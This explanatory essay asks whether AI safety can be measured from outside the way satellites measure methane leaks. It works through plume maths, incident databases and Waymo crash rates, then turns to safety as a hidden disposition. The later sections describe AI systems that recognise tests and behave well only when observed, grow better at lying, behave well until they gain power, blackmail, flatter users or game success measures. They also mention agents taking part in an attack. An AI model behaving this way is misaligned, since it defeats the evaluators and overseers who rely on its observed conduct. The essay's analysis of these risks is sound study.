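# Does AI safety have an outcome that outsiders can measure, as they can measure emissions?

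## What makes emissions measurable

AI safety is the work of keeping artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm through accidents, misuse, or behaviour their developers never intended. The companies that build the most capable systems publish safety policies, test results and promises. Regulators, insurers and customers must decide how far to believe them, and most have access only to the ordinary product.

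An oil company may say that its wells leak very little methane, the main component of natural gas and a strong greenhouse gas. Methane is invisible, but instruments in orbit can now measure the leak, so outsiders can check the claim. Other satellite images can show whether a supplier of beef or palm oil has cleared forest that it promised to preserve. People disagree about whether AI safety has anything comparable, and the answer depends a good deal on what makes emissions measurable.

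### Outcomes, proxies and inputs

An *outcome variable* is a quantity that measures the result people care about, rather than the effort or conditions behind it. An *input* is the effort, such as money, staff or hours of work. A *proxy* is something people measure in place of the outcome because they think the two change together.

At a gas field, the number of leak inspections each year is an input, the share of valves that pass inspection is a proxy, and the mass of methane that leaves the site each hour is the outcome. Any of the three can change without the others. A company can double its inspections but send the crews to the wrong valves, or every valve can pass inspection while an unlit flare nearby vents gas.

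Safety engineers describe a chain from a system's properties to harm, and *Measuring What Matters* (2025) applies it to the evaluation of AI systems. The chain starts with *attributes*, the observable properties of a system or its parts. An attribute that drifts outside its expected range creates a *hazard*, a condition that could lead to harm, and some hazards cause *harms*. Test scores for AI models belong near the start of the chain. They are informative about harm only to the extent that the later links hold, and outsiders know least about those links.

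*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a review of the standard tests called benchmarks, describes them as proxies of proxies because researchers turn an abstract idea such as safety into a set of prompts, then reduce the model's answers to a number. The review contrasts this with temperature, where two thermometers agree because both scales rest on physical reference points such as the freezing point of water. Only 38 per cent of the benchmarks in the review explicitly tied their definitions or proxies to an established framework, an outside regulation or a social standard, and even those ties are to agreed wording, which is a weaker basis for measurement than a physical reference point.

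Outside measurement matters because of *safety-washing*, the practice of presenting work or products as safer than the evidence shows. A gas company that announces it has halved its methane emissions risks being contradicted by anyone with a suitable satellite. But if an AI developer announces that its new model is much safer than the last, and supports the claim only with a budget (an input) or a score on tests it picked (a proxy), nothing outsiders later observe would necessarily contradict it.

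A company's claim may be true even if outsiders cannot check it. But honest companies also suffer when nobody can check, because their accurate statements look the same as a competitor's empty ones. Steven Hamburg, chief scientist at the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), an American campaign group, and leader of its MethaneSAT satellite project, made a similar point about gas producers in Inside Climate News' *MethaneSAT Releases First Global Assessment of Oil and Gas Climate Pollution*. He wanted measurements so that people could reward the companies that do well and also call out those that do not.

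### How a plume becomes a number

Methane absorbs sunlight at particular infrared wavelengths. A satellite such as Tanager-1, whose data the organisation Carbon Mapper uses to look for leaks, records the sunlight that the ground reflects, pixel by pixel. Software finds the pixels where light is missing at methane's wavelengths and converts the shortfall into grams of methane above the normal background per square metre of ground.

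Varon, Jacob and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying methane point sources from fine-scale satellite observations of atmospheric methane plumes*, worked out how to get from such a picture to a rate of leakage. Multiply each pixel's extra methane by the pixel's area, add up the whole plume, and the result is a mass M in kilograms. But M is only the amount of gas in the picture at one moment, and a regulator wants to know how much comes out each hour. The missing piece is how long the gas stays in the picture before it thins out and disappears into the background. If the plume has length L and the wind carries gas along it at speed U, that time is L / U. Dividing the mass by the time gives the flow:

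Q = M × U / L

Say a plume holds 500 kg of extra methane and is 1,500 metres long, and the wind speed is 3 metres a second. Gas takes 500 seconds to cross the plume, so the site must emit 500 kg every 500 seconds to maintain it, which is 1 kg a second, or 3.6 tonnes an hour.

The leak in the example is 36 times the threshold for a "super-emitter", which the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) defines as an oil or gas facility that releases at least 100 kg an hour, according to Gizmodo. The largest source in a recent survey of three US gas basins, a processing plant in Louisiana, averaged 1.56 tonnes an hour, according to National Herald's *Satellite analysis identifies US as ‘super-emitters’ of planet-heating methane*.

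Real plumes are ragged, so Varon and colleagues define the plume's length, L, as the square root of the area it covers. A length of 1,500 metres therefore means an area of 2.25 square kilometres. 500 kg spread over that area comes to about 0.2 grams per square metre, or about 2 per cent of the background of roughly 10 grams. The satellite they had in mind has a precision of 1 to 5 per cent in each pixel, so in any one pixel the leak is about as big as the noise. It stands out only because the plume covers some 900 pixels (at 50 metres a side) and random errors largely cancel over that many measurements.

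The estimated flow then depends heavily on which pixels the analyst counts as part of the plume. Varon and colleagues compare the small block of pixels around each point with a patch of air upwind, keep the points where the difference passes a statistical test at the 95 per cent level, and smooth the resulting shape. Drawing the boundary too wide adds noise, and drawing it too tight leaves out gas. *Plume Segmentation from MethaneSAT with Cross-Sensor Transfer Learning and Physics-Informed Postprocessing* (2026) notes that the boundary sets both the area over which the analyst adds up the mass and the length L, so any mistake in drawing it directly affects the estimated flow.

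The wind speed is the weakest part of the formula. Nobody measures the wind inside the plume, and turbulence spreads the gas in every direction anyway. Varon and colleagues therefore simulated 3,600 snapshots of plumes from sources whose strength they knew. For two-thirds of the snapshots, they calculated the value of U that gave the correct source strength and related it to the ordinary wind speed ten metres above the ground. They then checked the method on the remaining third. U is therefore a calibration factor with the units of a speed, and it varies by instrument. In *Analysis of Local Methane Emissions Using Near-Simultaneous Multi-Satellite Observations* (2025), a wind of 5 metres a second at the ten-metre height corresponds to a U of 2.55 for the Italian satellite PRISMA and 2.92 for NASA's EMIT instrument.

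Varon and colleagues put the error in the result below 25 per cent for sources of 1.5 tonnes an hour or more when there is a wind gauge near the site. Usually there is no gauge, and taking the wind from a weather database adds a further error of 15 to 50 per cent. This error is worst on calm days, which are also when plumes are easiest to spot. An error of 50 per cent would put the leak in the example anywhere from 1.8 to 5.4 tonnes an hour. That range is too wide for a precise bill, but it makes little difference to whether the site counts as a super-emitter, since 1.8 tonnes is still 18 times the threshold. The figure is useful because its error has a known size and a second analyst can repeat the steps and dispute any of them.

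Measuring cleared land takes less inference than measuring a methane plume. An analyst compares an image from before the company's promise with one from after it, marks the pixels that have gone from tree cover to bare ground, and multiplies their number by the area of a pixel. If each pixel is 30 metres on a side, 1,000 changed pixels make 90 hectares. The calculation needs no wind model, and the clearing stays visible for years, whereas a methane plume is gone within the hour. However, a storm, a fire or the harvest of planted trees can look like clearing in a single pair of images, and analysts can attribute the hectares to a particular company only if somebody keeps a reliable record of who controls the land.

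### Six conditions

Six conditions allow a figure like 3.6 tonnes an hour to settle an argument about a company's conduct: a common unit, a traceable source, known coverage, measurement that doesn't need the source's consent, a known link to damage, and warning before the damage is done. Emissions meet some of these conditions much better than others.

Emissions of a single gas have a common unit. A kilogram of methane from Texas is the same as a kilogram from Turkmenistan, so anyone can add the two, rank companies, or follow one site over time. Comparing different gases is partly a matter of convention, because someone has to choose the period. A kilogram of methane traps about 80 times as much heat as a kilogram of carbon dioxide over twenty years, but the multiple shrinks over longer periods because methane breaks down in the air. Measurement of AI risk is at a much earlier stage. *The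 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), an international research agenda, describes current approaches as generally lacking standardisation, repeatability and precision.

**Traceable source.** Sharp enough images can trace a plume to a particular tank or compressor. Carbon Mapper (2026) claims that Tanager's data can tie leaks as small as 100 kg an hour to their source. Identifying the owner is harder than finding the equipment. UCLA Law's *Methane Made in America* covered 1,097 plumes in three gas basins, and National Herald reports that the researchers could name a potentially responsible operator for only about a third of them. Public records do not always connect an emission to a facility, and several companies may hold neighboring leases.

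**Known coverage.** Finding no plumes is informative only if we know where and when the instrument was measuring. *Satellite Detects 166 Major Methane Leaks at New Mexico Oil and Gas* (Redfern, 2026) describes a study based on 50 images of New Mexico's part of the Permian Basin, the largest US oil field. Each image covered about 77 by 15 miles at nearly a single instant. Andrew Forkes-Gudmundson of the environmental group Earthworks told Redfern that together the images covered a "decimal-point percentage" of the study period. Clouds also hide leaks, and some leaks are too small to detect.

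Sources also switch on and off, which makes it hard to rule out emissions from any single site. If a facility vents gas one hour in ten and a satellite passes over it five times, the chance that all five images show no plume is 0.9 to the fifth power, or 59 per cent. In the UCLA survey, three of the ten largest emitters, including the top two, showed no plume in their most recent images. Their operators may have fixed the leaks, or the satellite may have passed when the sites weren't emitting.

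The same problem largely averages out over a whole region. If a tenth of the sites are venting at any time, a survey of thousands of sites will catch about a tenth of them venting, and the total will be about right as long as the timing of the flights is unrelated to the timing of the leaks. Sherwin and colleagues relied on this in a 2024 paper in *Nature*. They combined about a million aerial measurements of individual sites from 15 flight campaigns, and used simulations to estimate the emissions too small for the aircraft to detect. The campaigns covered six US regions that hold 52 per cent of the country's onshore oil production and 29 per cent of its gas production. Losses ranged from 0.75 per cent of the gas produced in one region to 9.63 per cent in another. Together, the six regions lost methane at roughly three times the rate in the official national inventory.

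Other independent estimates differ from this one and from each other. MethaneSAT reported oil and gas emissions 50 per cent above two widely used inventories. According to Gizmodo, MethaneSAT's data put Permian Basin emissions at 410 tonnes an hour, against the EPA's 104. An analysis by EDF, which has campaigned on methane for years, put US oil and gas emissions at more than four times the EPA's estimate. These studies cover different places and years, so some of the differences reflect real variation in emissions. The size of the gap between independent and official figures is still debatable, but all of the independent estimates are higher, which companies' and agencies' own reports would not have shown.

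Outsiders can measure a company's emissions without its consent. New Mexico requires operators to report all venting and flaring to the state. Gas Leaks Project and Earthworks went through images from the Tanager-1 satellite and counted 166 large leaks at 121 facilities between January 2025 and April 2026, few of which seem to have been reported to the state. The two companies with the most leaks in the count did not answer Redfern's questions. This did not affect the count, but it left the causes unknown, since, as Forkes-Gudmundson said, only the operators can explain why a leak happened. Finding the cause therefore usually takes the company's cooperation or a legal power to compel it.

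Official figures also depend on the state's consent. About 8,200 large emitters have had to report to the EPA every year, and the agency has built its national inventory from those reports (Chemnick, 2026, *EPA delays greenhouse gas reporting requirement*). In September 2025 the agency proposed ending this requirement for 46 categories of source (EPA, 2026), and early in 2026 it postponed that year's reporting deadline to October. In late October 2026, at a rally in Texas, President Trump announced the end of the previous administration's methane rules. Days earlier, a satellite had found a large plume near the rally site (Colman, Weise and Schonhardt, 2026, *New satellites see thousands of methane leaks. Governments shrug*). The record of that plume remains whatever happens to the rules. But satellites depend on their owners and funding, and they can fail, as MethaneSAT did when it stopped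 communicating after 15 months in orbit.

**Known link to damage.** Carbon dioxide emissions cause harm later, by warming the climate, which worsens heat and floods and raises sea levels. For anyone concerned with climate damage, emissions are therefore strictly a proxy. They can serve as an outcome variable because their link to warming is unusually well understood.

The authority here is the IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers*, from the UN's scientific panel on climate change, which describes the relationship between cumulative carbon dioxide emissions and warming as near-linear. Each 1,000 billion tonnes adds about 0.45 °C, with a likely range of 0.27 to 0.63 °C. One can check this roughly against history. People emitted some 2,390 billion tonnes between 1850 and 2019, which at 0.45 °C per thousand gives 1.08 °C, and the IPCC puts human-caused warming up to the decade 2010–2019 at 1.07 °C.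 (The match is partly luck: other greenhouse gases added warming over that period, and particles from air pollution took some away.)

Because warming rises in a nearly straight line with total carbon dioxide emissions, a tonne adds about the same warming whoever emits it and whenever they do so. Governments can therefore work with a budget. From the start of 2020, the world could emit about 500 billion more tonnes and have an even chance of staying below 1.5 °C. The amount of warming per tonne is uncertain by more than a factor of two, but the nearly linear rise is not in serious doubt, and a company cannot plausibly claim that its own tonnes are harmless. The rule applies less well to methane, which breaks down within a couple of decades, so its warming depends more on the recent rate of emission than on the total ever emitted.

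Measurement can warn of a single leak within days or weeks, before the damage is done. The UN runs an alert system that uses more than 35 satellites to notify governments and companies of major leaks. Carbon Mapper, a partner in the system and so an interested party, credits it with helping to stop over 40 leaks since 2022. Far more leaks have been detected than repaired, since surveys found 1,097 plumes in just three American basins in a year and a half.

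The lead time is much longer for the climate as a whole. The IPCC expects that even steep emissions cuts would take around 20 years to show up clearly in global temperature, because natural variation hides the effect until then. When emissions fell during the pandemic in 2020, air pollution fell measurably too, but any response in global temperature was too small to detect. By measuring emissions, a government can see in the first year whether its policy is working, instead of waiting about two decades for a clear change in temperature.

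### Three views of AI safety

AI safety has no agreed unit like the tonne of emissions, and people disagree about whether it could have one. Some hold that AI harms are events, which outsiders could count and divide by the amount of use, as road authorities do with crashes per mile. Others hold that safety is a tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions. On this view, a system has that tendency even if the conditions never arise, so its record can stay clean until it fails. Still others accept that nobody can measure the worst outcomes in advance, but think that early signs, such as near misses and bad behaviour in tests, track those outcomes closely enough to be measured instead.

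## The view that AI harms are events that can be counted

People who want to count AI harms point out that harm happens to somebody, at a particular time and place. A car hits a cyclist, or a scammer with a cloned voice empties a pensioner's account. If AI is getting safer, events like these should become rarer for a given amount of use. On this view, a risk that has never led to such an event may be worth studying, but it is a conjecture and shouldn't carry the same weight as a record of injuries.

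Such an event is usually called an *incident*. The term covers events in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm, although databases define it differently.

### Who holds the view

Sean McGregor began work on the AI Incident Database in 2018. In *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, he wrote that aviation collects its failures in order to learn from them, while AI companies had no such record and so kept making the same mistakes. His *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026) calls incident reporting the most effective way to measure and support technology companies' frequent claims that their products are getting safer.

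McGregor's editors work from news stories. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, does too. Its AI Incidents Monitor uses a machine-learning model to scan the press, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025).

The more philosophical part of the view comes from the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was either going to hit or it wasn't, and the 2 per cent only reflected imprecise measurements, which later observations cleared up. An estimated 10 per cent chance of nuclear war in the next decade is different, because the future is open and more observation is unlikely to settle it. Narayanan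 and Kapoor call risks like the asteroid *speculative*, because the true risk may be zero and nobody yet knows. They include catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system causes disaster by acting against its developers' or users' intentions.

They also distrust estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe. An insurer can price car insurance because there have been many accidents, and a poker player can work out the odds from the rules. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither a set of similar past events nor a precise model, so their estimates are personal judgments, which often differ by orders of magnitude.

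The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that a risk deserves lower priority because it is "speculative". Asteroid YR4 seems to support this objection, since a 2 per cent chance of impact was a very good reason to keep watching it. Narayanan and Kapoor want research that would settle such questions, so much of the disagreement is about what governments should do in the meantime. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), they argue that a government needs a stronger justification to restrict a technology because of anticipated harm than because of harm that has occurred. But they concede that misuse can happen quickly, because attackers don't have to wait for slow organisations to adopt AI, and they want governments to strengthen defences now.

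Bommasani and colleagues, who wrote at the request of California's governor, depart further from the pure version of the view. They favour *adverse-event reporting*, in which developers would have to report certain harms to the government and users could report them voluntarily. Regulators could then learn of harms that nobody had thought to look for. For example, Narayanan and Kapoor remark in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that most observers were surprised by the cases journalists call "AI psychosis", in which a chatbot seems to feed a user's delusions. But Bommasani and colleagues also think policy can rest on theory and simulation, since nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do enormous damage.

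People who hold this view disagree about the data too. Narayanan and Kapoor value the AI Incident Database but think it is distorted, because it includes an incident only after a journalist has decided to report it. Daniel Atherton, one of the database's editors, largely agrees. In *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026), he says that all reporting combined covers only a fraction of the harm people experience, though he thinks news is still one of the best public sources.

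### Driverless cars

Counting works best for driverless cars. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, has a standing order that requires every operator to report its crashes, so the record doesn't depend on news coverage. California separately collects collision reports from companies that run driverless cars on its roads.

The federal threshold for reporting a crash is low. According to Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, operators must report any physical contact that causes, or allegedly causes, property damage, injury or death. In 41 per cent of Waymo's reported crashes, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, every vehicle's speed changed by less than one mile an hour. Human drivers rarely report such crashes to the police. Comparing all reported crashes would therefore make robotaxis look much worse than they are, so the useful comparison is between crashes serious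 enough to appear in both sets of records.

The other quantity needed is *exposure*, the amount of use over which incidents could have happened. An *incident rate* is the number of incidents divided by exposure. If a fleet doubles its mileage and has 50 per cent more crashes, its rate has fallen by a quarter. Miles are a good measure of exposure for cars because each one is another chance to crash. Companies log them, and state authorities estimate how many miles human drivers cover in the same counties.

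Even when the miles driven are known, it is easy to compare the wrong crash rates. In 2022 the US had 5.9 million police-reported crashes, involving 10.5 million vehicles, over 3.2 trillion miles of driving. That is 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 *crashed vehicles* per million miles. A robotaxi company counts how many of its own vehicles crashed, so the comparable human rate is 3.3. Using 1.9 makes the company look about 75 per cent worse relative to human drivers than it is.

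By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The human benchmark comes from police records of passenger vehicles in the areas where Waymo operates, on the same types of road, excluding freeways. Waymo weights it towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Human crash rates vary widely by location, with 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in the San Francisco benchmark and 1.95 in the Phoenix one.

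| Crash class | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Waymo crashes, against number expected of human drivers | Reduction (approximate 95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 3 against 58 | 95% (85 to 99) |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 80 against 437 | 82% (77 to 85) |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 183 against 1,024 | 82% (79 to 85) |

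The counts follow from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The ranges use the exact Poisson method, a standard way to put error bars on a count, and treat the human benchmark as exact. Three is so small a count that chance could easily have made it one or eight, but eight would still be only about a seventh of the number expected from human drivers over the same distance.

Breaking the total down by type of crash shows where harm remains. Waymo's cars had 7 injury crashes with pedestrians against an expected 93, but 88 front-to-rear injury crashes against an expected 169. All of these figures include crashes regardless of who was at fault.

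A crash record does nearly everything that a measurement of methane does. The unit is the same for all drivers, the operator of each car is known, and a crash is itself the damage, so nobody has to show that it leads to damage. A few hundred crashes give warning of the next few thousand, though not of any individual crash.

### Objections to the comparison

Waymo has an interest in the result and also decides how to present it. In June 2025 it refocused its public page on the most severe outcomes, according to Waymo (2025), though figures for minor collisions are still available in downloadable files. The company says anyone can check its work. It lists the federal report number of each crash, and its methods have passed peer review. This lets outsiders check the crashes, though they still depend on the information the federal form requires (NHTSA dropped the zip code in June 2025 and restored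 it in September). The miles are harder to check because they come from Waymo's own files.

The serious-injury count also has a weakness. Waymo relies on police reports to judge how bad an injury was, and it marks a crash "unknown" if it can't get the report in time. If six such crashes turned out to be serious, the total would be 9 against 58, still 84 per cent fewer.

Another complaint is that the average human driver sets a low bar, since the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or driving old cars. Someone choosing between a Waymo and a sober taxi driver would want a different comparison. Waymo answers that it is trying to estimate how the roads would change from their present state, and that nobody publishes the mileage of drunk drivers or the full crash record of taxis. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re partly tested the point about old cars by comparing insurance claims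 over 25 million miles. Waymo's cars had 92 per cent fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven cars in general, and 90 per cent fewer than human-driven cars of model years 2018 to 2021. So the newness of the car explains little of the gap. Sobriety may explain more, but these data aren't enough to tell.

The benchmark also limits where the result applies. Analysts point out that the cars travel only on pre-mapped urban roads (Quartz, 2026). None of the five areas gets much snow, and the adjustment for location doesn't account for time of day, although human crash rates are higher late at night.

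NHTSA estimates that about 32 per cent of injury crashes are never reported to police, and Waymo raises the human benchmark for reported injuries to allow for this. Even if the correction is too generous to Waymo, removing it lowers the benchmark from 3.77 to about 2.6 crashes per million miles, and Waymo still has roughly three-quarters fewer injury crashes. Waymo makes no such correction for airbag deployments or serious injuries, which probably favours the human drivers.

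A harder problem is that Waymo pools all its driverless miles across many versions of its software, because smaller slices would contain too few crashes to compare. The record therefore describes an average of past software and is only indirect evidence about the current version. Waymo also doesn't compare deaths separately, because its fleet has not yet driven enough miles.

### Why language models have no natural mile

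A car crash happens where and when the car is being driven, and there is little doubt about which car was involved. Harm from a chatbot may come weeks after it is used, and to someone who has never used one. Narayanan and Kapoor describe an attacker who uses AI to scan social media profiles, pick targets and write personalised emails that trick people into giving up their passwords. None of these tasks is malicious in itself, and the plan connecting them exists only in the attacker's own software, so the model's developer could read every request and find no incident.

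Booth reports that more than a third of the incidents in the AI Incident Database since 2023 involved an unknown developer, usually because the press names the platform where a scam circulated but not the tool used to make it. Those incidents can't be counted in any company's incident rate.

Exposure is no easier to measure. Developers publish little about how their models are used. Bommasani and colleagues report that in a 2024 index of openness, developers scored an average of 15 per cent for information about the downstream impact of their models, their lowest score in any area. They suggest that the services hosting models could report numbers of queries or users. Even with full disclosure, someone would have to choose a unit for measuring exposure.

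A conversation is the unit of AI use most like a car journey, because it is easy to log and has a beginning and an end. But one conversation may be a request for a recipe, while another may be the fortieth in a month with a lonely person who is losing touch with reality, where the harm builds up over all forty. The number of conversations also depends on product design, since people may have fewer, longer conversations with a chatbot that remembers earlier sessions.

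Many developers bill by the token, a short piece of text that a model reads or writes, so exact totals exist. But tokens measure the volume of text, so the number of incidents per token can fall without users being any safer. Suppose users suffer 10 incidents over a trillion tokens, and the next model uses three times as many tokens for the same work because it reasons at greater length. If the same users again suffer 10 incidents, the rate falls by two-thirds.

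Counting users makes more sense for harms that accumulate in a person, such as dependence on a chatbot, and it would let researchers borrow methods from public health. But it doesn't account for how much each person uses the system, and it misses victims who aren't users. Around the start of 2026, xAI's chatbot Grok began to produce sexualised images of real women and minors, at an estimated 6,700 an hour by one count. The people in the pictures didn't need to have an account to be harmed. A few heavy abusers could also do most of the damage while the rate per user stayed low.

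An incident rate for agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, could use hours of operation, as an airline might use flight hours. But a faster agent does more in an hour, and an hour spent tidying a spreadsheet isn't comparable to an hour with an administrator's password. Agents also work in parallel. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in the attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, and it is unclear whether that should count as one incident or hundreds in a rate per agent-hour.

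If millions of schoolchildren start using a chatbot for homework, all four denominators grow and the rate of serious harm falls, even though the model hasn't changed. Waymo deals with the equivalent problem by weighting its benchmark according to how much its cars drive in each area of a city, but nobody has comparable data on how risk varies between kinds of conversation. Chatbots also have no baseline like the human drivers Waymo compares its cars with. The nearest substitute is what Bommasani and colleagues call *marginal risk*, the risk beyond what society already accepts from older tools such as search engines, but nobody has a rate of serious harm for search engines.

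Harms will be easier to count for some uses of AI than for others. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some applications to resemble transport, where people can usually trace harm to a product, and others to resemble social media, where researchers still dispute the harm after years of study. For a system that only checks prescriptions, evaluators could sensibly count harms per thousand prescriptions and compare that rate with pharmacists' rate. A general-purpose chatbot does thousands of different jobs and would need a different unit for many of them.

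### Learning from accidents

The main objection to counting is that a count covers only what has already happened. The best reply is the example of aviation. McGregor attributes its safety record to the industry's habit of analysing and archiving every failure, which meant that each accident made the next one less likely.

This was possible partly because people could report mistakes without ruining themselves. NASA collects confidential safety reports on behalf of the aviation regulator, and US reporting schemes offer limited immunity from enforcement. McGregor calls this a blameless culture. Aviation also had time to learn. A crash could kill hundreds of people, but the industry and its investigators remained, and they could apply the lesson to thousands of similar aircraft still flying.

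AI has little of this so far. McGregor explains that a company's honest account of a harm may become evidence against it in court. Companies have new reason to worry about this, because in March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with about two thousand other lawsuits waiting on the outcome. He advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements, which may make products safer but gives outsiders nothing to count. He thinks governments should begin with security incidents, because they already have a tradition of sharing those.

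Compulsory reporting is of limited help. The EU's AI Act and California's law on frontier models cover only the most serious or safety-critical incidents, and the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* warns that even events like the Hugging Face attack could go unreported. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence of low compliance even in a much older system, the mandatory reporting of adverse reactions to vaccines.

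Governments could fix these problems of law and habit. But there may not be time to learn from AI accidents, because a sufficiently bad first one would leave nobody to apply the lesson. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that organisations don't hand important decisions to untested systems. In their example, if a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignores traffic laws or tries to steal the paperclips, its owners will shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusts it with more. On this account, small incidents reveal which systems are dangerous, and counting those incidents is enough.

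A system's record in small jobs shows how safe it would be in large ones only if it behaves much the same in both. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that a system might behave well only until it had enough power to misbehave, and that leading models have already shown some deception. They regard this as an engineering problem that developers can test for. If they are wrong, even a long, clean record would be very weak evidence of how the system will behave when the stakes are high.

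## The view that safety is a disposition, hidden until it fails

A long, clean record would not reassure someone who thinks of safety as a *disposition*, or tendency. A wine glass that spends forty years in a cupboard is fragile the whole time. On this view, an AI system that would empty a company's bank account if it had the chance is already dangerous, even though, until it has that chance, its incident count may be the same as that of a system that would never do so.

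### Why "it would break if struck" fails

For much of the twentieth century, philosophers defined a disposition by what would happen if someone tested it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) calls this the simple conditional analysis. By this definition, a glass is disposed to break when struck if and only if it would break if struck. Gilbert Ryle, Nelson Goodman and W. V. Quine accepted this analysis.

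In 1994 C. B. Martin published a counterexample. A wire is *live* if it is disposed to carry current when a conductor touches it. If a device senses the touch and instantly cuts the supply, the wire is live as long as nobody touches it, but everyone who tests it will find it dead. Philosophers call such a disposition *finkish*, after Martin's name for the device, the electro-fink. Lewis (1997) points out in *Finkish Dispositions* that a fast circuit breaker is nearly the same thing. It lets a little current through but breaks the circuit before the shock can kill, so the wire's disposition to electrocute people never shows.

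Two years earlier, *How to Speak of the Colors* (Johnston 1992) had described a fragile cup with packing inside it. When glass breaks, a few bonds give way, the cup deforms, and then many bonds give way at once. The packing prevents the deformation, so the cup survives a blow although the glass is unchanged. Johnston calls this *masking*. He also imagines a shy chameleon that is green in the dark but senses when someone is about to look at it and blushes red, so nobody who looks at it ever sees its real colour.

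Bird (2004), in *Antidotes all the way down?*, adds that a poison is still a poison when the person who swallows it has already taken the antidote. Saying that poison kills "in the absence of any antidote" does not easily repair the definition, because nobody can list every antidote, and even trying requires knowing how the poison works. Bird also describes a bad-tempered man who thinks anger is a sin. When provoked, he might take a fast-acting drug that makes him placid, or he might stay furious and keep quiet, and an onlooker would see a calm man either way.

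AI systems have close equivalents. A developer may put a separate filter between a model and its users to block dangerous answers. The filter works like the packing, because users see refusals while the model behind it is still disposed to answer. A model that behaved well only because it recognised a test would resemble the chameleon, and there is some evidence that models can recognise tests.

Not all philosophers accept these counterexamples. Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen say that the packed cup isn't disposed to break when struck, only to break when struck *without the packing*, which is a different disposition. A regulator could similarly test only the filtered AI product, since that is what customers use. Lewis's argument about finkish dispositions relied on the principle that exact duplicates must have the same dispositions. That principle counts against Choi and Gundersen's view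 too, since an identical cup without packing is plainly fragile. Yet Lewis himself leaned towards their treatment of the packed cup, a tension that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. AI models can actually be duplicated, and anyone who obtains a copy of a model's *weights*, the numbers that determine its behaviour, has the same model without the filter. On either view, it makes sense to test the model both with and without the filter.

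Duplicates also make hidden tendencies easier to study. A glassmaker can learn how fragile a production line's glasses are by smashing a few, and AI evaluators can run as many identical copies of a model as they like. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) offers a mathematical model for measuring *propensities*, systematic tendencies such as biases or personality-like traits. Adding propensities to measures of ability improved predictions of how AI systems would perform. So evaluators can measure a tendency they can't see directly, as long as they can create convincing conditions that bring it out.

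An alternative is to look inside the model. Lewis assumes that every disposition has a *causal basis*, such as the structure that, together with a blow, makes a glass break. An engineer may be able to examine that structure without striking the glass. Zare's *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers altered the internal representations of emotion concepts in Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. This changed how often the model resorted to blackmail, flattered users, or gamed the measure of success instead of doing the task, so the researchers had evidently found something that helps cause these behaviours. But predicting what a model would do in a situation nobody has tried is much harder. Zare also warns that different internal organisations can produce the same output, so approved outputs alone can't establish that a model is *aligned*, meaning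 that it reliably acts as its developers intend.

### Four reasons to distrust good behaviour

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, reached a similar conclusion without the philosophical argument. In *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* (2022), he wishes that AI safety research worked like car safety research. Companies crash-test cars and try them on quiet roads. These tests reveal most faults, and the worst case is usually a handful of accidents and a recall. Karnofsky gives four reasons why apparent success in AI safety research could be misleading.

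Suppose a developer finds that its model sometimes deceives people, changes the training, and then catches fewer deceptions. The model may have become more honest, better at lying, or better at judging when it would be caught and honest only on those occasions. The number of incidents caught falls in all three cases, so it can't show whether the model is safe or only seems safe. Karnofsky names this problem after Lance Armstrong, who won the Tour de France seven times while doping and seemed unusually clean while many rivals failed drug tests.

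This can happen without the system intending anything. In an experiment on simulated evolution, Charles Ofria wanted to remove mutations that made his digital organisms copy themselves faster. Whenever a mutant appeared, he measured its copying rate in a separate test environment and deleted it if it copied faster than its parent. Copying rates rose anyway, because the surviving organisms stopped copying when they received the inputs used in the test.

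*Norms at a Price* (2026) argues that training AI by reward has the same weakness. One model may follow a rule for the rule's sake and another to avoid detection, and no behaviour observed in such training can distinguish them. The paper draws on the philosopher David Gauthier, who argued that being a sincere co-operator is advantageous only if others can read your intentions better than chance and exclude cheats, leaving the cheats worse off. If nobody can read a model's disposition, genuine compliance earns no more reward than a good imitation.

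There is some evidence of this problem, since leading models have already shown some deception, as even Narayanan and Kapoor accept. That makes Karnofsky's second and third explanations real possibilities, but it doesn't show that the good behaviour of current models is mostly pretence.

**Will good behaviour last once the system has power?** An AI system might behave well while people can still modify it or shut it down, and differently once they can't. Similarly, Shakespeare's King Lear divides his kingdom between the two daughters who flatter him, and they turn on him once he has given up the throne.

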